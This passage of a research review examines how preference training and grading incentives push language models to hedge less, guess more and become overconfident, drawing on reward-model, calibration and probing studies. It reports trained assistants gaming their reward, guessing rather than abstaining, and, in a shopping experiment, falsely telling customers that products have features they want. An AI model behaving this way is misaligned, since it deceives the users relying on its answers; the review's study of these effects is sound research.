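A penalty of 1 therefore corresponds to people choosing the direct version 73% of the time. A much weaker preference can still remove most of the hedging. If people chose the direct version 55% of the time, d would be 0.2, and with β = 0.05 training would reduce hedging from 40% to about 1% on the easier question and from 80% to about 7% on the harder one. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because averaging over many labels reduces random disagreement but not a bias that pushes the judgments in one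 direction (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*).

The derivation also assumes that every hedge lowers the reward by the same amount. In practice, rewards vary with the phrasing, and the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which analyzes models' tendency to agree with users, shows how this can reverse the direction of a bias. For hedging, suppose direct answers always score 1, while 95% of hedged answers score 0 and 5% score 3. Hedged answers then score 0.15 on average. With β = 2, training lowers the odds of hedging by 29%, but with β = 0.5 it nearly triples them, because the model learns to use the few hedged phrasings that score well.

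The formula describes the end point of ideal training, but real training uses a limited number of steps and prompts. That end point also depends on the starting model, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) emphasises. If people had no preference between hedged and direct answers, d would be 0, and a model that hedged 10% of its answers before training would still hedge 10% afterwards. A low rate of hedging after training therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward model penalised hedging.

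### Reward models that mark down hedged answers

The most direct evidence of a penalty comes from reward models themselves. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five: three from the Skywork series, one from the research institute AllenAI and an older one built on a small language model called DeBERTa. They took questions with known answers from four datasets and put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some of the answers. In their view, a good reward model should rank the four possible combinations in this order:

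right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

This order allows a reward model to score a right answer lower for a needless hedge, but a hedge should raise the score of a wrong answer. All five reward models generally scored the direct wrong answer higher than the hedged wrong one. Hedging the right answer also reduced how often they ranked it above a wrong one, by 22.6 percentage points on average. On maths questions, the larger Skywork model based on Llama scored a hedged right answer higher than a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

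To repair this, Fein and colleagues took the difference between the reward model's average final-layer hidden states for hedged and for direct answers, scaled to a length of 1. They removed this direction v from each hidden state h before the model computed its reward:

new h = h − (v · h) v

The experiment used about 500 questions for most datasets and didn't retrain the reward model. The table shows how often each model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer on MMLU. It also shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost across all four datasets when the right answer was hedged. A negative loss means that hedging the right answer raised accuracy.

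| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer preferred, before repair | After | Accuracy lost, before repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 48.9% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 2.9% | 82.9% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 6.1% | 69.7% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 28.3% | 80.4% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 2.4% | 47.1% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, was 70.1% both before and after the repair. The direction also worked on ordinary responses. In 257 RewardBench2 pairs where the repair changed which response the reward model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 2.4 for the previously preferred ones.

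The results also bear on the assumption of a fixed penalty. On MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen scored the direct version of a right answer above the hedged version 99.8% of the time when it could pick out the right answer, and 98.7% of the time when it could not. After the repair, the figures were 69.6% and 49.7%, so its preference for directness now depended on whether it could pick out the right answer. The AllenAI model's preference already depended on this before the repair on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong options, where the figures were 84.6% and 23.5%. On that dataset it also scored hedged wrong answers above direct ones, the one exception to the general pattern.

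Removing a direction can also discard useful information. In a second test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to right and wrong answers and measured how closely the reward model's preferred label followed correctness. Removing the direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork model based on Qwen, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one based on Llama, which initially had the highest correlation. Removing only half of the component along that direction avoided this drop.

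Some developers deliberately penalise hedging, because a model that hedges everything can avoid being marked wrong without telling the user anything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, sets a limit on hedges based on the description's length and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge over the limit. Five excess hedges cut the reward by 39%. The penalty is meant to stop the model from gaming its judge, but it applies whether or not the model has good reason to be unsure.

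### Earlier evidence from reward models and annotators

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, had already found a similar bias for numerical confidence. They took pairs of responses from an existing test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of a response differed only in this score, reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, even if the test's creators had marked that response as the worse of its pair. Leng and colleagues also compared two models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm) and the other with DPO. Both gave a wider range of confidence scores before this training and mostly high ones after it.

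They proposed two remedies. PPO-M changes the reward model. It takes the better and the worse response from each pair, adds a high and a low confidence score to both, and continues training the reward model to minimise

loss = −log σ( r(better, high) − r(better, low) ) − log σ( r(worse, low) − r(worse, high) )

High confidence now earns more on the better response and less on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It first removes the confidence statement and scores the remaining text, which gives r₀. It then computes

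r = r₀ + 2 (r₀ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where r̄ is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 2. A response that scores 3 earns 3.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 2.4 if it states 20%. A response that scores 1 earns 0.2 at 90% and 1.6 at 20%.

Both remedies improved calibration over standard PPO on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In one maths comparison, PPO-M lowered ECE by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Another version of PPO, which included the same requests for confidence but kept the original reward model, produced worse calibration than either remedy. This suggests that the reward model's bias was part of the problem.

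Both methods, however, tie confidence to the reward model's scores or the annotators' judgments of a response, not to whether the answer is true. Unlike a Brier score, PPO-C also favours extreme ratings, because its reward is linear in s. Stating 100% maximises the expected reward when a response's expected score is above average, and stating 0% does so when it is below.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced the bias against hedging to the people who compare answers. They tested a reward model, the same DeBERTa model that Fein and colleagues later included, on questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, those with expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain" scored 0.82, and those with hedges scored −1.86. They also counted these expressions in the datasets used to train the model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts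 that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators slightly preferred plain text to text that stressed its certainty.

This seems to conflict with another of their findings. When prompted to express how sure they were, the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. The odds formula can reconcile these findings. The DeBERTa model scores expressions of certainty 2.68 points higher than hedges. With β = 1, training on those scores would multiply the odds of expressing certainty rather than hedging by about 15, although both would become rarer relative to plain statements. A prompt that asks for an expression of confidence discourages plain statements, so the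 model chooses mainly between the other two. This is only a possible explanation, because OpenAI and Meta may not have used reward models with similar scores.

Bias against hedging is also less certain in human annotators than in reward models. Zhou and colleagues compared different texts, so the hedged ones may have had worse answers. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), people graded responses against a reference answer, and hedges lowered the graders' accuracy only from 87.3% to 87.0%. Language models given the same task were biased against hedged answers. People may ignore a hedge when they know the right answer and count it against a response when they don't, but neither study tested this directly.

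A model can sound sure just by stating an answer plainly. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw trivia questions with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. When the reply opened with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Training that removes hedges can therefore make users overconfident in a model's answers, even if it doesn't add expressions of certainty.

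### From a biased reward to an overconfident model

A bias in a reward model doesn't always show up in the language model it trains. Fein and colleagues did not train any language models with their original or repaired reward models. Lamparth and colleagues used one of the original reward models, the Skywork model based on Llama, to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. That reward model had a hedging penalty of 27.1 percentage points, but the language model's stated confidence and accuracy were unchanged after 600 steps of training.

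Confidence rose only when Lamparth and colleagues also penalised length, by subtracting 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The responses became shorter, and the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions, while its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. They conclude that blocking one way of gaining reward pushed the training towards another. A length penalty also penalises hedging directly, because at 8 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token hedge loses 0.8 points.

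The starting model had already been through preference training and may have had little hedging left to remove, which could explain why the reward model alone had no effect. Ordinary training prompts also rarely ask for a confidence rating, so a penalty on hedged prose might not change the ratings. The result shows that the derivation can't be used to predict, from a reward model's bias alone, how much a real model's confidence will rise.

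### When a guess pays

A different incentive comes from grading answers as right or wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess in an exam because a blank earns nothing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

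p − λ(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero, and answering beats abstaining, when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Answering pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

Ordinary grading sets λ to 0, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score "I don't know" below a flawed answer.

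Grading can affect a model directly, through training rewards, or indirectly, through benchmarks. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers uses the λ = 0 rule during training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) treats such training as the always-answering case of its own method, which adds a penalty for errors. Developers use benchmarks to choose training methods and decide which models to release. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

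*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also reports a test of whether a known penalty changes the result, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a precaution, each model answered SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered every model's score, for instance from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini. When the prompt stated a scoring rule equivalent to λ = 1, the precaution raised every score, and Gemini's went from 0.46 to 0.55. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the precaution all four still had negative scores at λ = 3 and λ = 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Because errors persist even when the prompt states a different rule, ordinary grading can't fully explain them unless training has made guessing a habit.

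Ordinary grading gives models very little incentive to guess on some questions. One question in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* asks for Adam Kalai's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing gains less than 0.003 points on average. Grading is a more plausible cause of such guesses if the model learns to guess on questions where it has a fair chance of being right, then carries the habit over to questions like this one.

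### Wording an answer and deciding whether to give one

Ordinary grading affects whether a model answers, while a penalty on hedging affects how it words the answer. If only correctness is graded, "I'm not sure, but I think it's Glasgow" gets full marks when Glasgow is right, and "I don't know" gets none. A reward model that penalizes hedging gives the Glasgow answer a lower score even though it is correct, but may not penalize "I don't know".

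The odds formula shows how differently the two incentives act. Suppose the starting model answers a question directly 30% of the time, hedges its answer 40% of the time and says "I don't know" 30% of the time. Its answers have an even chance of being right and training can't improve that, so answering earns half a point on average under ordinary grading. The table uses β = 0.5 and a hedging penalty of 1, and its figures are rounded.

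| Training reward | Direct answer | Hedged answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Hedging penalty only | 46% | 8% | 46% |
| Ordinary grading only | 37% | 49% | 14% |
| Both | 65% | 12% | 24% |

Direct answers become the usual response only when training combines the hedging penalty with ordinary grading. The penalty alone makes "I don't know" more common, while hedged answers become more common under ordinary grading without the penalty.

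Fixing one incentive can therefore leave the other in place. Correcting a reward model's bias against hedges doesn't make abstaining score better than guessing under ordinary grading. A penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining worthwhile, but a hedged wrong answer loses as many points as a direct one, so the model gains nothing by admitting that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that scoring answers only as correct, incorrect or abstained ignores phrases such as "I would guess". To reward such phrases as well, a score has to depend on both the confidence expressed and whether the answer is correct, as it does in training methods that reward honest confidence.

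## What preference training changes inside the model

A biased reward could explain why an assistant hedges less than its base model, but showing that a real model learned to suppress uncertainty requires comparing the model before and after preference training. The internal uncertainty signal must persist while the model expresses less uncertainty. The earlier model must also have hedged more often when it was wrong, because otherwise there was no link between hedging and error for training to suppress.

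The comparison should also separate preference training from supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes first and trains the base model to imitate example responses. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant mixes the effects of these two steps, which make up most of post-training.

### Facts and truth in the hidden states

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their instruct versions and with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning. They prompted the models to label simple statements as TRUE or FALSE.

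To find where the models store facts, they used patching. They gave a model a false statement, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one hidden state with the one at the same token and layer from a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France". They then measured

M = log( P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") )

A high value means the replaced hidden state carries information about the fact. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map, and in all the models the high values were at the subject, the object and the last token. On seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and instruct versions correlated at 0.98 or more in both model families. The correlation was above 0.99 for the set of facts taken from the fine-tuning data, where training would be most likely to have changed the map.

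These correlations make the maps look more alike than they are. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so a high correlation mainly shows that the same few places stand out. At individual places in the Llama maps, the strength of the effect differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hidden states patched from the base model into the later versions nearly always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Post-training had kept the old representations of facts and added new ones that the base model could not use.

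In the second experiment, Du and colleagues looked for a truthfulness direction, computed as the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones. They found high cosine similarity between the directions from the base, fine-tuned and instruct versions. They also used each direction as the weights of a probe, fitting it on five topics and testing it on a sixth. The table gives the accuracy for Llama.

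| Test topic | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on instruct model | Base probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe worked as well on the instruct model as the instruct model's own probe, averaging 93.2% compared with 92.7%. In Mistral, the averages were 89.0% and 87.2%. Steering gave similar results. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction in the Llama instruct model moved its answers between TRUE and FALSE by 66% to 90% of the largest possible change, compared with 62% to 88% for the instruct model's own direction.

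The same methods did detect a change in how the models refuse harmful requests. Adding its own refusal direction to the Llama instruct model made it refuse all 100 harmless requests, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8. Du and colleagues took the two directions from different tokens in differently formatted prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the contrast suggests that the truthfulness direction's stability is real and that the method would have detected a large change.

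The experiment is weaker evidence that a model's uncertainty about its own answers survives training, because it used unambiguous statements supplied by the researchers. Servedio and colleagues found that classifiers of this general kind did little better than chance on answers that models had written. A direction that separates "Paris is in France" from "Seattle is in France" could therefore survive training even if the signal that predicts the model's own mistakes did not. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the fine-tuned Llama came from a different developer and was not an earlier stage of the instruct model.

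### Where token probabilities become overconfident

Post-training has a more visible effect on token probabilities. The best-known example is a pair of calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model was much less so. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. *DiCal* (2026) presents similar plots for the openly available Llama 3.1 8B. The base version is well calibrated on MMLU, but the post-trained versions are overconfident.

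*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) isolates the preference step by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use a proper loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, while DPO does not.

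Preference training can make calibration worse even when the preference data doesn't favour confident wording. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 4B on the same data in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated probabilities, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. No person judged the DPO pairs. The preferred response was always the correct label, and the rejected one was a random wrong label or, for maths and trivia, an empty response.

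The odds formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that the right answer wins every comparison, but the model can tell only that answer A is right with probability q. Over many such questions, A wins a share q of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is then higher than that of answer B by log(q/(1 − q)), and the odds formula gives

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

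If the starting model is calibrated, its odds are already q/(1 − q), so training raises them to the power 1 + 1/β. With q = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the odds go from 7/3 to (7/3)³, or about 12.7, and the model's confidence rises from 70% to 93% even though it has learned nothing new about the question. The Qwen experiment used a β of 0.05, which would make the power 21 and the model practically certain, though real training normally stops well short of that point.

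### Repairing calibration with one number

Overconfidence of this sort is reversible. A model turns its raw scores z into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The normal temperature is 1, and higher values make the probabilities more even. With two options, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. In the example above, a temperature of 3 would bring 93% back to 70%.

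In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested the calibration of an RLHF model trained from one of their own base models. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. When there are two options, that temperature lowers 99% confidence to 86% and 90% confidence to 71%.

Adjusting a single temperature can't add information about individual questions. With two options, it leaves the order of the answers by confidence unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same. If RLHF had made the model 99% sure of every answer, right or wrong, the new temperature would have lowered them all to 86%, and the calibration curve would have shrunk to a single point. A curve that follows accuracy across a range of confidence levels shows that the RLHF model's probabilities still distinguished answers that were more likely to be correct from those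 that were less likely. Using the same temperature for all three evaluations also makes the result more convincing than fitting one for each.

Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature can't repair. Later work found limits to temperature adjustment. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts, so they trained a small addition to the model that predicts a temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Choosing a good temperature also requires graded answers, as *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) points out.

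This repair also doesn't work for hedging. A hedging penalty multiplies the odds of hedging by a fixed factor, whereas changing the temperature raises them to a power. In the earlier example, the penalty reduced hedging from 40% to 8% on an easier question and from 80% to 35% on a harder one. If hedging is treated as a choice between two options, a temperature of 2.5 would raise these rates only to 28% and 44%. No temperature could raise the second rate above 50%, because changing the temperature can't change which option is more likely. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that models still preferred expressions of certainty to hedges at the maximum temperature.

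If preference training acts partly like a lower temperature, entropy neurons might be responsible. These are units in the last MLP block with large output weights that can make the token probabilities more even or less even without changing which token ranks first. Du and colleagues picked the ten strongest candidates in each model. Base and instruct versions shared eight of the ten in Llama 3.1 8B and nine of the ten in both Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and the shared neurons had nearly identical weights. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence, but they compared only the weights. A neuron's effect also depends on how active it is, which training could have changed through earlier layers.

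### Hedging that never followed errors

A model has learned to suppress its uncertainty only if it expressed that uncertainty in words before training, so a loss of calibration in the token probabilities is not enough to show suppression. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) measured uncertainty in both the output probabilities and the wording of Llama 2 models, before and after RLHF. It used semantic entropy, among other measures, for the probabilities and counted the hedge words in each response for the wording. The first five rows of the table show how well each measure separated right from wrong answers, as an AUROC. The last row shows how well each separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as what colour of iPhone Einstein preferred.

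| Questions | Semantic entropy, base | Semantic entropy, RLHF | Hedge words, base | Hedge words, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| SciQA (science) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Answerable or unanswerable | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

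RLHF made the models more confident and their answers less varied, but semantic entropy ranked answers about as well after RLHF as before, averaging 0.69 and 0.68 respectively over the first five rows. This agrees with the temperature result. Hedge words were a poor guide to errors in the base models, averaging 0.54, and remained poor after RLHF. Training therefore had little informative hedging to suppress, except perhaps on CoQA.

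RLHF improved hedging on unanswerable questions. A filter based on hedge words in the RLHF model's responses could catch nearly half of these questions while wrongly flagging 10% of the answerable ones. Human raters may well reward an assistant for pointing out that a question has no answer but mark it down for doubting an answer it gives. A model trained on such ratings would learn to point out unanswerable questions but not to express doubt about its own answers.

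Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, studied a model that had no preference training at all. They trained it from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language that writers in China used until the early 20th century. With 318 million parameters, it is tiny by current standards. To measure its internal uncertainty they used perplexity, which is higher when the model finds a text less predictable:

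perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token) )

where n is the number of tokens. They wrote 92 prompts about real historical events and 92 about invented ones, such as an order from a Tang emperor to conquer the Arab Empire. Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events and 74.7 for the invented ones. It was highest, at 132.8, when a real event included one invented detail, as when the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying.

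The model's expressions of uncertainty did not follow this pattern. Chen and colleagues sampled 30 to 50 responses to each prompt and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of", which appeared in 8.3% of responses to familiar questions and 3.5% of responses to unfamiliar ones. The likely reason is that the model learned such phrases as part of a familiar style, since officials in the old texts often begin with the humble formula "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in detail. The difference comes from seven checkpoints of a single training run, so the researchers treat it as suggestive. Over those checkpoints, the gap in perplexity between real and invented events grew, while hedging on unfamiliar questions stayed between about 2% and 8%.

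Chen and colleagues also tested seven older English and Japanese models without preference training. Five had higher perplexity for invented events, but none expressed more uncertainty about them. The researchers conclude that models need explicit training, such as RLHF, to admit ignorance. Their experiments show only that these models didn't admit it without such training. Still, the conclusion fits what Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2, where later training connected an existing signal for unfamiliar names to refusals.

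Perplexity is a rough stand-in for uncertainty here because it measures how surprising a text is to the model, not how likely the model's own answer is to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found with GPT-3 and Llama 2 that larger base models can also hedge when a prompt invites it. They also found that models shifted towards expressing certainty after RLHF, which is the best evidence that training suppresses expressed uncertainty. But that finding concerns how often models hedge, and the Llama 2 results suggest that base models' unprompted hedges were a poor guide to their errors. Similarly, for numerical ratings, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence in a base model were almost unrelated.

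### Why stated confidence sometimes improves

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that instruction tuning can even help. They tested 23 base and instruct models from five families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They compared confidence as measured by token probabilities, agreement among ten samples, stated percentages, and hedging phrases. To quantify the hedges, they asked native speakers of each language what range of confidence each phrase conveyed.

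Instruction tuning generally improved how well token probabilities and agreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones, but worsened their calibration. For percentages and hedges, it improved calibration. This is the opposite of what simple suppression predicts, since the model's expressed confidence moved closer to its accuracy while the calibration of its token probabilities got worse. (The study calls the token probabilities and sample agreement "internal", but did not examine hidden states.)

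This result conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that stated confidence was worse calibrated in instruct models than in base models. Differences in the prompts may be one reason. Terranova and colleagues attribute the improvement to instruct models' ability to follow instructions and produce structured output, so some of the base models' errors may reflect difficulty giving a rating. Zhang and colleagues reduced that difficulty by showing their base models two worked examples.

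A general push towards confidence can also improve or worsen calibration depending on how confident the model was before training, which varies with the model and prompt. If a model gets 60% of its answers right and states 30% for all of them, its ECE is 0.30. Training that raises every rating to 80% would lower the ECE to 0.20, although the ratings would still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model had started at 60%, the same training would have raised its ECE from 0 to 0.20. Some of the ratings that Terranova and colleagues collected were too low, falling below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

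Stated confidence can also end up better calibrated than token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports this for GPT-4, even after temperature adjustment. The loss of calibration shown in OpenAI's plots did not fully carry over to the confidence GPT-4 stated to users.

### The missing experiment

The decisive test would track a probe for a model's own errors across the base, supervised, preference and reinforcement learning stages, and measure how much uncertainty the model expresses at each one. No published study appears to have done this. The test is now feasible because OLMo's developers release the model from each stage. Several groups have already used these releases for parts of the work.

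*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested a probe for truth at four stages of OLMo 3's training. The probe made fewer errors after post-training, regardless of how many labelled examples were used to fit it. But most of the signal developed earlier. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the error rate fell from 0.286 near the start of pretraining to 0.111 in the finished base model.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether OLMo 2 7B could recall which task the prompt had paired with which name. A probe's accuracy at reading the right pairing rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off through DPO and reinforcement learning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the full design, though it studies a different property, whether a model recognises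 that it is being tested. Post-training strengthened the internal signal of this recognition more than it strengthened the signal's correlation with what the model wrote, which never exceeded 0.05 in the base models or 0.15 in the final ones.

Other studies examine a model's own errors, but not across the preference stage. In *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), a probe read the hidden state just before a model filled in a value in a call to an external tool, and predicted whether the value would be correct. Its AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.99 both before and after fine-tuning. Sarfati and colleagues compared maths probes before and after training with rewards for calibrated confidence, but caution that they cannot conclude whether the signal is stable, because their probe's data overlaps with the model's training data. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) applies probes to 13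 checkpoints from reinforcement learning, but for planted arithmetic errors, which Goel and colleagues found to be a poor guide to whether the final answer would be wrong. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) covers the other half of the experiment by evaluating the stated confidence of OLMo models after each stage of post-training.

A study that combined the two halves would need to fit the probe both once on the base model and again at each training stage. The base-model probe can fail at later stages because the direction has moved, even if the information is still there. In the work on evaluation awareness, the probe directions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reasoning training were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, but in the smaller model their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72.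 Refitting the probe at each stage avoids this problem, but each refitted probe may learn something new from the labels.

The model's answers also change with training, so a change in the probe's score could come from a different mix of errors. Running every version of the model on the same fixed set of answers, as well as its own, would separate this effect from changes in the hidden states. A classifier fitted to the output scores should serve as a baseline. When Ravulapalli and Chadha ran one on a late checkpoint of Pythia 1.4B, a small base model, they detected no advantage from using the hidden states on questions the model got wrong.

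Finally, the researchers would have to sample many responses to each question. With only one response per question, they couldn't tell whether training had penalized all hedging equally or had removed the connection between hedging and error.

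## A shopping assistant trained to please its users

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares what shopping assistants tell people with what they appear to believe, before and after a single round of preference training. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested assistants that ran on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They call the versions before this training base models, but these already answered customers as assistants do, so the comparison isolates preference training better than one between a base model and an instruct model. These versions also admitted ignorance mainly when they lacked the information, so their expressions of uncertainty were informative and training could suppress them.

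### Rewarding the customer's first impression

In each scenario, a customer chooses among three products, such as microwave ovens, and asks which have a particular feature. The customer sees only the prices. The assistant's prompt also lists eight features of each product, and some entries read "not specified".

The assistants came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, and no people took part in the training. The model picked the more satisfying of two conversations without first finding out whether the chosen product had the feature. The researchers trained the assistants on 10,000 of these comparisons, using PPO or DPO.

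They also scored how well each purchase served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. As PPO training of Llama 2 went on, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. When the simulated customer learned the outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, satisfaction and the score both rose. The damage therefore came from training on feedback given before the customer knew the outcome, not from reinforcement learning in general.

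### Fewer admissions of not knowing

*Machine Bullshit* used three versions of 1,200 scenarios, which differed only in what the assistant knew about the requested feature in the cheapest product: it was present, absent or not specified. The most tempting falsehood is that the cheapest product has the feature, because the customer most wants to hear that. Another language model then judged what each reply claimed. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

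| Feature in the cheapest product | Claims it is present, before | After | Leaves it uncertain, before | After | Says it is absent, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. Its positive claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the feature was not specified and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was absent.

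In one example, a customer needed a microwave with a quick-start button, and the prompt didn't specify whether the cheapest of the three options had one. Before training, the assistant told the customer that this wasn't specified. After training, it claimed that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

If the three versions are equally common, Llama 3's claims that a feature was present were correct 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards, compared with 33% for guessing. Its claims that a feature was absent became much rarer but slightly more reliable, with the share that were correct rising from 75% to 79%.

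Under the odds formula, a fixed reward for positive claims would multiply their odds by the same factor in every row. The actual factors were about 6 when the feature was present, 21 when it was not specified and 16 when it was absent. Training therefore made positive claims more common and also weakened their link to the facts. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became "largely indifferent" to the truth, but it still made fewer positive claims when the feature was absent.

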